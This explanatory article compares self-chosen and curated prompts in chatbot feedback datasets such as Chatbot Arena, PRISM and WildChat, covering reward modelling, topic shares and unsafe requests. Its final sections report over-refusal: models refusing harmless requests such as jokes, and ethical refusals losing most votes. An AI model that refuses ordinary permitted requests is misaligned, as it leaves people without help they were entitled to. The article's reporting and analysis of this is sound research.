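# Self-chosen and curated prompts in conversational feedback datasets

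## What are self-chosen and curated prompts, and why does the difference matter?

Conversational feedback datasets record the messages people typed to a chatbot, called prompts, along with the chatbot's replies and, usually, which replies those people preferred. Developers use them to train chatbots and to rank them against one another. In many projects, the people who judge the replies also write the prompts, and they ask whatever they like. Other projects shape the prompts, with anything from a line of instructions to a finished list of questions.

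A self-chosen prompt is one whose topic and wording the participant decided. A curated prompt is one that a project wrote, commissioned on a set topic, or selected from a larger pool by stated criteria. The difference matters because every vote concerns replies to a particular prompt. A person who asks for a limerick and prefers one limerick to another gives evidence about limericks, which may or may not apply to tax advice.

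### One comparison, from prompt to vote

Chatbot Arena is a free public website that university researchers opened in April 2023 and that its operators later renamed LMArena and then Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how visitors vote. A visitor accepts the terms of use and types a prompt, such as a request for a short speech for a colleague's retirement party. The site picks two models, hides their names, sends the prompt to both and shows the two speeches side by side. The visitor votes for the better one or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone who cannot decide can keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The site reveals the names only after the vote.

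Each such contest is called a battle. It produces a preference comparison, which is a record of the prompt, the two replies and the person's choice between them. People choose between the replies instead of grading them because the site's operators saw no way to get so many strangers to grade by the same standard.

Other projects arrange the same step differently. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at the AI company Anthropic in which workers picked one of two replies at every turn of a conversation, so each conversation typically produced about four comparisons. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) documents the volunteer project OpenAssistant, in which people wrote the prompts and most of the replies, and other volunteers ranked the replies.

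### Two uses for the votes

The better-known use is training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, hired labelers write example answers, and the developers train a language model to imitate them. Labelers then compare replies from the model, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a labeler would prefer. Finally, the language model replies to new prompts, the reward model scores the replies, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to get higher scores. This last step uses the reward model's scores instead of human votes on about 31,000 prompts, so any error the reward model learned from its training data passes directly into the finished chatbot.

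To get from votes to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one side wins. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give it in this form:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two replies, and r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives to reply y on prompt x. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", the bar means "given", and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. If Δ is r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), the right-hand side simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), so it depends only on the gap between the two scores.

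Training needs a measure of how badly the scores fit the votes. That measure is the loss:

L = the average, over all comparisons in the dataset, of log(1 + exp(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)))

Here y⁺ is the reply the person chose, y⁻ is the reply they rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize L and so make the observed votes as probable as possible under the model.

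Suppose an untrained reward model scores the two retirement speeches 1.2 and 0.2. The gap Δ is 1, so the predicted chance that the visitor prefers the higher-scored speech is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. If the visitor chooses that speech, the comparison adds log(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.31 to the sum used to compute the average. If the visitor chooses the other speech, it adds log(1 + exp(1)) = 1.31, and training then pushes the two scores towards each other more strongly than it would have pushed them apart had the visitor chosen the higher-scored one. Chess ratings and some chatbot rankings use the Elo scale, on which a gap of 1 is about 174 points by Bai and colleagues' conversion.

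L is an average over comparisons, so if 40% of the comparisons come from coding prompts, so do 40% of its terms. When a reward model can't become more accurate on one kind of prompt without becoming less accurate on another, training will favour the more common kind.

The other use is ranking. Here the formula keeps its shape, but each model m gets a single score ξₘ in place of a score for each reply:

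P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + exp(ξₘ′ − ξₘ))

The operators of Chatbot Arena fit these scores to all the votes at once, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models with higher scores. The scores are not broken down by the prompt x, so each model has a single score covering requests for sonnets and database queries alike.

Chiang and colleagues correct for an imbalance in how often models are paired. The site pairs models of similar strength more often than others because the outcomes of those contests are uncertain, and the fitting procedure weights the votes as if all pairs had met equally often. The procedure has no corresponding weight for prompts, which enter in whatever proportions visitors supply them.

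### How much say a project takes over the prompts

Chatbot Arena is at the self-chosen end of the range, since visitors get an empty text box and can ask anything. Its operators chose this design because they expected it to bring in varied prompts and give people a reason to use a free service.

The lightest way to steer people's prompts is to give a short instruction. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset built to study disagreement between people. Participants wrote their own prompts after a one-line invitation to talk about anything, about something tied to their values, or about something controversial. Anthropic and OpenAssistant took similar approaches. Anthropic asked its workers either to seek help with any text-based task or to provoke the model into harmful replies, and let them choose the topic. OpenAssistant's guidelines asked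 volunteers for diverse and challenging prompts. Other volunteers then checked each prompt for spam and unsuitable content, and a lottery decided which ones received replies.

A project can also let people ask whatever they like and then select from their prompts afterwards. Most prompts in RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, began as messages that chatbot users typed for their own purposes and agreed to share through a collection called WildChat. Malik and colleagues used automatic classifiers and manual checks to sort a large pool into subject areas, kept around 3,000 prompts at first (some from other sources), and ended with 1,865. These are curated prompts by the definition above because the researchers chose which ones to keep, even though users wrote them.

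Quotas go further and fix how many prompts each topic gets. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-bench, a chatbot test with ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, role-play, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities with social science. The quota applied to the researchers, who wrote the questions, and not to the people who voted. For InstructGPT, a looser example, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to write prompts that matched uses customers had named when applying for access.

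The 80 MT-bench questions were a fixed prompt set, at the curated end of the range. The 58 judges, mostly graduate students, wrote no prompts of their own. They voted on replies from two anonymous models to questions from the list, and each could skip up to five questions when unsure. The research group LMSYS published about 3,300 of these votes in its *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, on the same day as the first batch of votes on visitors' own prompts, which are at the other end of the range.

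A fixed set of prompts makes some measurements easy that are hard when users choose their own. Several judges can vote on the same pair of replies, so Zheng and colleagues could measure how often people agreed with one another on MT-bench. They did not do this for Chatbot Arena, where the visitor who writes a prompt is normally the only person to vote on the replies. The drawback of a fixed set is that MT-bench's 80 questions do not change. Developers can train on them, by accident or deliberately, and anything the questions do not cover stays untested.

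### Who took part, and how many

The five datasets below recur throughout the literature. The counts in the first four rows are from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), and those for PRISM are from Kirk and colleagues.

| Dataset | Size | People | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 338,704 conversations | 143 | Paid crowdworkers |
| OpenAssistant | 66,497 conversation trees | 13,500 | Volunteers |
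| Chatbot Arena, first release | 33,000 conversations | 13,383 | Unpaid visitors |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations | 210,479 | Unpaid visitors |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | Paid, £9 an hour |

The figures in the size column use different units, so they are not directly comparable. Bai and colleagues list batches that add up to about 162,000 comparisons for Anthropic HH (the initials stand for "helpful" and "harmless"). This is a little under half the figure in the table, possibly because the table counts the chosen and rejected versions of each exchange as two conversations. An OpenAssistant "tree" is a prompt with all the replies and follow-ups that branch from it, but 52,159 of the 66,497 trees are single prompts that never received a reply, and only 10,968 are complete. LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected from the same website as the Chatbot Arena release, between April and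 August 2023, but it includes chats with a single model. It records what people asked, but has no votes to show what they preferred. The number of people listed for it is a count of internet addresses.

The number of contributors can also make a dataset look more diverse than it is. Roughly 20 of Anthropic's workers produced about 80% of its data, so the habits of a few people could shape the whole collection of prompts. Köpf and colleagues report a similar but less extreme concentration among their volunteers.

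Payment plausibly affects what people ask, though none of these projects tested this experimentally. An unpaid visitor to a free site has come for a reason, even if only curiosity about a new model, while a paid worker has to keep thinking of things to say. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition, and thought that workers who had done the task many times might have drifted towards more esoteric conversations. Workers on the platform that paid by the task also had an incentive to finish conversations quickly.

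### Prompt mix, target mix and covariate shift

A dataset's prompt mix is the share of each kind of prompt in it or, formally, the probability distribution p(x) over prompts. In the InstructGPT reward-model data, for example, 45.6% of customers' prompts were requests to generate text, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were requests for brainstorming.

The target mix is the prompt mix q(x) for which a reward model or an evaluation is meant to be valid. Ouyang and colleagues describe it as "a distribution of prompts on which we want our model to produce aligned outputs". They drew most of their training prompts from customers and tested on prompts from other customers, which kept the two mixes close. Few public datasets have that advantage, and people who use them often don't state their target. Chiang and colleagues say Chatbot Arena's prompts accurately reflect real-world use. But Zheng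 and colleagues, a largely overlapping team working with data from the same site, warn that the topics in their sample might not match real-world ones.

Covariate shift occurs when p(x) and q(x) differ but people's preferences on any given prompt stay the same. It can reverse a ranking. Suppose model M beats model N in 70% of battles on coding prompts and 40% on letter-writing prompts. On a site where 80% of prompts are about coding and 20% are about letters, M wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% of battles and leads by about 100 Elo points. In an office where the shares are reversed, M wins 46% and trails by about 28 points.

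The mix of prompts affects reward models less directly, since their scores depend on the prompt. A reward model that had learned the right score for every reply to every prompt would be right under any mix, but real ones learn from limited data and learn least about what few people asked. Bai and colleagues checked that their reward models' scores matched the frequency of workers' choices, and then trusted those scores "at least on-distribution with the training set", meaning on prompts and replies like those in the training data.

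Adjusting the shares of prompts to match a new use does not fix the result if preferences also differ. A new use often involves different people as well as different prompts, and people can disagree about the same two replies. Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, for example, agreed only about 63% of the time.

A model ranking from a dataset with one mix of prompts carries over safely to another mix if the gap between the models is about the same on every kind of prompt, because the share of each kind then doesn't matter. A reward model carries over if its training data included enough of each kind of prompt in the target mix for it to learn what people in that setting prefer. Whether either condition holds depends on the particular data, so someone has to check, starting with what people actually ask.

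## What do people ask when nobody sets the topic?

Programming is the most common subject on sites where visitors can ask anything and vote on the replies. In 2025 it accounted for about a quarter of prompts on Chatbot Arena, compared with about 4% of messages to ChatGPT. Differences in counting explain little of that gap, which is probably mostly due to who uses each site. Role-play is harder to measure because researchers categorize it differently and often count it together with fiction or small talk.

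### Early users in 2023

LMSYS-Chat-1M covers April to August 2023, so its users were early adopters, and few people still use the models they talked to. To find its topics, Zheng and colleagues extracted every prompt, including follow-ups, from a random sample of 100,000 English conversations. They dropped prompts of fewer than 32 or more than 1,536 characters. They then used a small language model to turn each remaining prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

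The k-means algorithm then sorted the embeddings into 20 clusters. It starts with 20 centre points, assigns each prompt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The researchers gave GPT-4 the 100 prompts nearest each centre and asked it to summarise their topic.

One paper reports that most questions concerned coding and software, which took up five of its 20 clusters. Three clusters held unsafe requests, and the others covered uses such as general knowledge, business questions and help with writing.

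The clusters are only a rough guide to what people asked. K-means puts every prompt in exactly one cluster, however badly it fits, and GPT-4 received at most 2,000 prompts, all typical of their cluster. The length limits removed one-word greetings and long pasted documents. Because follow-ups counted, a long debugging session could count many times as much as a single question. Two clusters also contained many prompts with the same template, which scripts may have sent. Zheng and colleagues left removing duplicates to later work, which is one reason to take their warning about real-world use seriously.

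ShareGPT is a collection of ChatGPT conversations from the same period that users chose to publish. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023) found that 19.9% of requests in ShareGPT were for help with coding and 21.3% were for help with writing. People don't publish their chats at random, so ShareGPT isn't a representative sample of ordinary ChatGPT use either, but it suggests that heavy technical use in 2023 was not limited to one website.

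### Chatbot Arena in 2025

The more recent figures come from LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, released with 140,000 conversations from 17 April to 25 July 2025. The shares below cover the redesigned version of the site, which opened on 27 May. LMArena counted only the first vote in each session, so a visitor who kept voting in one long conversation counted once. The definitions come from *Chatbot Arena Categories*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues.

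| Category | Share of prompts | What puts a prompt in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.33% | Meets enough of seven criteria, such as complexity and domain knowledge |
| Coding | 25.78% | Code, commands or names of programming languages |
| Instruction following | 21.01% | Detailed instructions, such as a required format |
| Multi-turn | 17.76% | More than one turn of conversation |
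| Long query | 13.46% | More than 500 tokens (word pieces) |
| Creative writing | 11.65% | Calls for originality or artistic expression |
| Math | 6.94% | Calls for calculation or logical deduction |

The shares add up to 134% because the categories overlap. A long, detailed request for a computer program could belong to four of them. Only coding, creative writing and math are subjects, and the other categories describe a prompt's difficulty or form. A request for a good restaurant in Lisbon may not fit any category, so the table gives little information about what people ask outside those three subjects.

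The mix of prompts has also changed over time. Li and colleagues found that the shares of hard, instruction-following, coding and math prompts had all grown since the site opened in April 2023. Hard prompts were more common during the school year, perhaps because students used the site for homework. LMArena later compared prompts from before and after 17 April 2025 and found that hard and coding prompts had increased substantially, while instruction-following, math and creative writing prompts had declined.

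The fall in instruction following was largely an effect of new labelling. A language model decides which prompts belong in that category, and LMArena had replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3, which applies the label more sparingly. Two numbers give the size of the effect. Precision is the fraction of labelled prompts that deserve the label, and recall is the fraction of deserving prompts that get it. If T prompts deserve the label and the classifier gives it to L prompts, then the number of correct labels equals both recall × T and precision × L. It follows that:

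L / T = recall / precision

LMArena measured recall and precision on a small test set, where the correct labels for a prompt were those that at least two of four large language models assigned. For instruction following, the old classifier had a recall of 0.886 and a precision of 0.566, so L / T was 1.57 and it labeled 57% too many prompts. The new one had a recall of 0.698 and a precision of 0.886, so L / T was 0.79. Given the same prompts, the new classifier would therefore label about half as many as instruction following.

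The same calculation applies to the other categories that depend on this classifier. The switch would raise the measured share of hard prompts by about 20%, lower that of math by about 4% and leave that of creative writing unchanged. Some of the growth in hard prompts may therefore also be an artefact of the switch, although the effect would vary with the prompts.

The new classifier can't have caused the increase in coding, which a simple rule identifies by looking for code and programming terms. But the rule also scans the replies, so the coding share could rise if newer models put code in more of their answers, even if visitors asked for the same things.

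### The same questions on ChatGPT and WildChat

OpenAI can see what people ask when they aren't being asked to vote on the answers. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model classified each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no human read the messages.

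About 77% of messages fell under practical guidance, information-seeking or writing. Tutoring and teaching alone made up 10.2%, and how-to advice 8.5%. Computer programming made up 4.2%, mathematical calculation 3%, and games and role-play 0.4%.

Technical help, which includes programming, calculation and data analysis, fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming had moved to coding tools and agents outside ChatGPT. If so, the 4.2% figure, which covers only ChatGPT, is a poor estimate of how much people use language models for code. The paper also cites an analysis of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in which 33% of work-related conversations were about programming.

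OpenAI has since extended the series to September 2026 with *Signals individual data* (2026). This dataset covers only accounts that individuals manage and leaves out the coding agent Codex. OpenAI cautions that it therefore probably understates business and technical use.

Two papers that quote worldwide figures from the series agree that practical guidance has the largest share, at 28.8%, but they differ on writing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its main title with Chatterji and colleagues' paper, gives writing as 21.5% and technical help as 8.5%. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) gives writing as 28.1%. The papers may have used different months, which would matter because writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages in the year to July 2025.

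Ma and colleagues mainly study WildChat, which gave people free access to a chatbot in return for permission to collect their conversations. They sorted the 37,845 conversations from users in Australia, dated April 2023 to July 2025, into OpenAI's categories. The shared categories make WildChat and ChatGPT easier to compare with each other than with Chatbot Arena.

| Topic | ChatGPT | WildChat (Australia) | Chatbot Arena |
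|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4.2% | 6.07% | 25.78% |
| Mathematics | 3% | under 3% | 6.94% |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | 5.85% | no category |
| Fiction or creative writing | part of writing | 8.48% | 11.65% |
| Games and role-play | 0.4% | part of self-expression (16.73%) | no category |

The WildChat figure for mathematics is the technical help figure minus the programming figure. Ma and colleagues reused OpenAI's categories and did not recheck the labels by hand, but Chatterji and colleagues had tested the original classifiers against human judgement on WildChat conversations. The larger uncertainty is whether one country's users are typical. In Ma and colleagues' samples from several countries, the share of WildChat conversations about work ranged from 40.9% in the United Kingdom to 83.8% in China.

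Some everyday uses are missing from the voting data because the 140,000 Arena conversations come from the site's text-only section. Messages about images and other media, for example, rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

Arena and ChatGPT also differ in language, though by less. Slightly more than half of the Arena prompts were in English. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English.

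### Why programming takes up so much of Chatbot Arena

A change of classification method may move the Arena's programming share by a few percentage points, but the gap between it and OpenAI's share is more than 20. LMArena's keyword rule might count a request to translate an email that mentions Python as coding, while OpenAI might count it as translation. But Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the same Arena release by subject, with one topic per prompt, and still put programming and software development at about 30%. OpenAI's programming category is also fairly broad, since it includes explanations of programming concepts as well as requests for code.

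An audience of programmers would be enough to produce such a gap. Chatterji and colleagues matched about 130,000 ChatGPT users with public information about their jobs. Among people in computer-related occupations, 57% of messages concerned work, and 37% of those work messages asked for technical help. Work-related technical help alone therefore made up about 21% of all their messages (0.57 × 0.37). For people in non-professional jobs, the figure is about 3% (0.40 × 0.08). A site that drew most of its visitors from computer-related occupations would have a coding share close to the Arena's, even if they asked the same things they ask ChatGPT.

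Jung and colleagues also attribute the skew to an excess of developers and AI practitioners. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the main fields of LMArena's dataset don't include the voter's occupation. The operators' efforts to attract visitors support the explanation. Zheng and colleagues write that they kept people interested by regularly publishing model rankings, which presumably appeal most to people who work with language models. Nationality seems to matter less than occupation, since India had the highest programming share of the four countries in the 2026 study, at only 7.6%.

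Free access is a weaker explanation for a high share of programming conversations. WildChat and Chatbot Arena are both free, yet programming made up only 6.07% of the Australian conversations on WildChat.

Free access may still influence who uses a site and what they send. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so a free site that provides its models could be especially useful to people there who need them for work. This might help explain why such a large share of WildChat's Chinese conversations are for work. A site with no fee or registration also makes it easy to send prompts in bulk, as the templates in LMSYS-Chat-1M suggest. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed instructions related to the image generator Midjourney from WildChat before training a model on it.

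A skewed collection can still be varied. Jin and colleagues took 500 requests from each of three datasets and measured the average distance between their embeddings, where 0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.865 for WildChat users, 0.848 for HelpSteer2, which hired annotators rated, and 0.751 for Anthropic HH. Anthropic's workers also chose their own topics, so freedom of choice doesn't guarantee variety. The number of people may matter more, since a small group of workers produced most of Anthropic's data.

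### How much of it is role-play?

Suppose one person asks a chatbot to play a ship's captain and exchanges lines with it all evening, another asks for a short story about a captain, and a third writes "You are an experienced captain" and then asks how to anchor in strong wind. A broad definition of role-play could cover all three requests, while a narrow one would cover only the first.

OpenAI's categories separate them. The first belongs to "games and role play", which is part of self-expression. The story belongs to fiction, which is part of writing, and the anchoring question would probably count as how-to advice. Chatbot Arena has no category for role-play. Li and colleagues' examples of creative writing include a prompt in which the user tells the model to pass as human in a Turing test and says that its "roleplay" begins now. But they list a prompt that starts "You are an expert mathematician,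 answering questions from me" under math. The Arena's 11.65% for creative writing is a poor measure of role-play, since it also includes jokes, poems and questions about the meaning of life, and leaves out some prompts that give the model a part to play.

Chatterji and colleagues give the narrowest estimate, reporting that games and role-play make up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages. People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so that share would be around 10 million messages a day.

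The 0.4% figure could underestimate role-play overall. The sample excludes users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, banned accounts and deleted conversations. Teenagers may role-play more than adults, and people may be especially likely to delete embarrassing conversations. The researchers also took only one message per conversation, so a 200-message role-play had no more chance of being sampled than a single question.

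For WildChat, the available figure is only an upper limit on role-play. Ma and colleagues classify 16.73% of the Australian conversations as self-expression, which combines role-play and games with greetings, small talk and personal reflection. They report an equivalent share of 7.5% in OpenAI's worldwide series. Fiction accounts for another 8.48% of the Australian conversations, so counting stories as role-play would give a much higher total. The public version of WildChat also omits conversations that automatic filters flagged as toxic, which probably removes a good deal of sexual role-play.

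The average hides a sudden rise in self-expression, which was generally below 10% of the Australian conversations in 2023 and 2024 but reached 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. Ma and colleagues suggest that people had grown more familiar with chatbots and begun to use them for more personal purposes. That may be right, but a few heavy users or an automated script could also cause a swing this large in one country's share of one site. Jin and colleagues found that some WildChat users return repeatedly to role-play with the same characters, so a few enthusiasts could account for many conversations. Counting the different users in each month would help distinguish these explanations.

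LMSYS-Chat-1M provides less evidence about role-play. Zheng and colleagues did not label individual prompts as role-play, and k-means would tend to scatter such prompts across clusters. A pirate adventure might land among stories and a sexual scenario among unsafe requests.

Some much larger figures are not shares of all conversations. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), role-play accounts for 43.3% of topics when people treat ChatGPT as a companion. People treated it as a companion less often than as an assistant or adviser, so role-play's share of all conversations must be far lower. Chatterji and colleagues also mention a 2025 ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders that puts therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders compiled it from forum posts and articles, and people may be more willing to post about an emotional conversation with a chatbot than about a spreadsheet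 formula.

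## Why do self-chosen prompts include so many unsafe requests, and how do they affect the votes?

About one conversation in twenty in LMSYS-Chat-1M contains text that an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe, and most of that text is sexual. The site was free, required no registration and offered several models with no safety training. All three probably contributed, but nobody has tested how much each one matters. The effect on votes is better documented. A model that refuses a request on ethical grounds wins only about 8% of those head-to-head comparisons, so a reward model trained on the votes can learn to score refusals low.

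### What the classifier flagged

Zheng and colleagues ran every message through OpenAI's moderation API, a classifier that scores text for several kinds of harmful content. They counted a conversation as flagged if the classifier flagged any message in it, whether the user or the model wrote it. Of the million conversations, 54,427 were flagged. Of these, 33,968 (62%) were flagged for sexual content, 21,167 for harassment, 9,499 for violence, 3,591 for hate and 863 for self-harm. A conversation can be flagged for more than one category.

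A request is flagged whether an adult asks for an erotic story or for help threatening a neighbour, so a flag doesn't mean that anyone was at risk.

The classifier also misses many potentially harmful conversations. Zheng and colleagues found many without a flag when they read samples, and warned that the true number is probably higher than the flagged count. They built a hard test from 110 messages that an earlier version of the classifier hadn't flagged, 25 of which were harmless. A newer version scored 0.36 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. Because the test used only messages the earlier version hadn't flagged, it can't be used to estimate how many unsafe conversations are missing from the count.

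The count excludes some unsafe requests because none of the five categories covers non-violent crime. OpenAI later added a category for illicit activity. In a study of refused Chatbot Arena prompts, described below, this was the most common flag, applying to 443 of 796 flagged prompts.

### Did users pick a model to suit the request?

Zheng and colleagues also give counts for seven models. They call a conversation an "attempt" if the classifier flagged at least one of the user's messages. The shares below follow from their counts.

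| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% |

Vicuna-33B had 5% of these conversations and 26% of the attempts. It was an open model without safety training, and visitors could select it by name, alone or beside another model of their choice. Some people who wanted explicit material may well have sought it out. Llama-2-13B-chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, is near the bottom of the table. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) labelled refusals in the same conversations and found that this model refused 68% of risky prompts. People who noticed these refusals had a reason to choose another model.

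Permissiveness can't be the whole explanation. Alpaca-13B also had no safety training, yet its share is about a fifth of Vicuna-33B's, while GPT-4 had safeguards and a higher share than Vicuna-13B. Vicuna-13B was the site's default model, so its total includes conversations with many casual visitors who never chose a model. Vicuna-33B may have drawn more attempts because it had weak safeguards and wrote better than the smaller open models, but the table isn't enough to confirm that.

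The counts also don't show how often users chose the model themselves, because they pool chats with a selected model and anonymous battles, in which the site picked the models. They include duplicate prompts, and the public data has no user identifiers, so a few persistent people or a script could have produced thousands of Vicuna-33B's attempts. Among conversations in which the classifier flagged Vicuna-33B's own text, 93% had a flag for sexual content. Either many people with the same interest or one person reusing a template could have produced that pattern.

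A model's replies may also affect which conversations count as attempts. A conversation counts if any user message in it is flagged, so a model that complies may receive more flagged messages later, while an immediate refusal may end the conversation. Kireyev's results give some support to this. Chatbot responses are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation to estimate how refusing the first message affects the chance that the user sends another. Among 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal reduced that chance by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven and had no clear effect in the other six. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on WildChat's riskier prompts, the estimate was positive but very uncertain, and Kireyev attributes it to persistent users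 who kept retrying the refused request. Refusals can therefore change the mix of prompts, because some users leave and others resend the same request.

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) fitted a statistical model to LMArena votes that covers both whether people send risky prompts and which reply they prefer. They concluded that strict moderation by companies with proprietary models leaves room for weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. That fits the Vicuna-33B figure, but they predicted market shares from a model of votes, and nobody in the data had to switch chatbots.

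### Is PRISM really so much cleaner?

Kirk and colleagues describe PRISM as less toxic than earlier datasets and put the rate of flagged texts at 0.06%. But their appendix lists 634 flagged texts out of 106,554, which is 0.6%, so the figure in the main text seems to have a misplaced decimal point.

Neither figure is comparable with the 5.4% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations. The PRISM figure is a share of single texts, and nearly two-thirds of those are model replies, which the researchers had asked the models to keep to 50 words. The classifier flagged 1.7% of participants' prompts (454 of 27,172) but only 0.2% of the replies.

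If each flagged prompt came from a different one of PRISM's 8,011 conversations, 5.7% of conversations would contain an attempt as Zheng and colleagues define it, compared with 4.4% for the seven models in the table above. If the flagged prompts all came from ten-turn conversations in which every prompt was flagged, the share would be about 0.6%. The published totals are compatible with either case, so they don't establish that PRISM's participants made fewer unsafe requests. The dataset includes a flag for every text, so counting the conversations that contain a flagged prompt would settle the question.

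The kind of unsafe content does differ. Of the texts PRISM's participants wrote, 387 were flagged for harassment and only 21 for sexual content. Kirk and colleagues invited participants to make some conversations controversial, which probably shifted the mix towards insults and prejudice. Participants were also paid, and knew that researchers would store their messages under an ID linked to a survey about them. This probably discouraged some from asking for erotica.

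### How refusals fare in the votes

The most direct evidence comes from *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), which analyses 49,938 Chatbot Arena battles, each with one prompt and two replies. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which correctly classified 88% of replies in a held-out test. The classifier distinguishes ethical refusals, where the model objects to the request, from technical refusals, where the model lacks the information or ability. It also identifies disclaimers, where the model expresses a reservation but still attempts the task.

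| Reply | Share of replies | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave a normal reply, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time. In Pasch's regression, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.4, after controlling for which models took part, how long the replies were and how closely they matched the prompt.

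Both replies in a battle answer the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't by themselves produce the gap. Kireyev objects that the study makes no causal adjustment, and a model might indeed refuse mostly where its answer would have been poor anyway. But that tendency would have to explain a very large gap.

Many of these refusals were probably mistakes. OpenAI's moderation API did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. If a visitor asks for a joke and only one model tells one while the other lectures, a vote for the joke is sensible feedback.

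Refusals did somewhat better on flagged prompts, where they won 11% and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% on the rest. On prompts flagged for illicit activity, they won 15%, lost 34% and tied 51%. Pasch takes this as a sign that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. Alternatively, the other model may have been more likely to refuse these prompts too, which would turn losses into ties. The breakdown by category doesn't account for the other model's response. Refusals lost more often than they won in every category.

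PRISM's participants reacted in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues looked through battles between a few models for features that might explain the scores, then tested those features in a regression on all the replies. Refusals significantly lowered the score, and so did statements that the model, as an AI, has no personal opinions, though by less. All the features together, including length and formatting, explained only 6% of the variation in scores. A refusal may still lower a score by a lot, since a rare event can have a large effect each time it happens and explain little of the overall variation.

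People also dislike refusals that have nothing to do with safety. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with a statement that the system couldn't answer. Adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but overall satisfaction was still slightly lower than among participants who saw no refusals.

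How a model declines seems to matter more than why the person asked. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 participants judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out anything a person could act on, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The asker's motive made almost no difference. In Pasch's Arena data, ethical refusals also did better when they were longer or engaged with the prompt.

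### From lost votes to reward models and leaderboards

The Bradley-Terry model turns these results into scores. Leaving out ties, ethical refusals lost 51 battles for every 8 they won. Those odds correspond to a score gap of log(51/8), about 1.85, or around 320 Elo points. A reward model that fitted the votes would on average score a refusal that far below the reply it faced, and a chatbot trained to maximize those scores would learn to refuse less.

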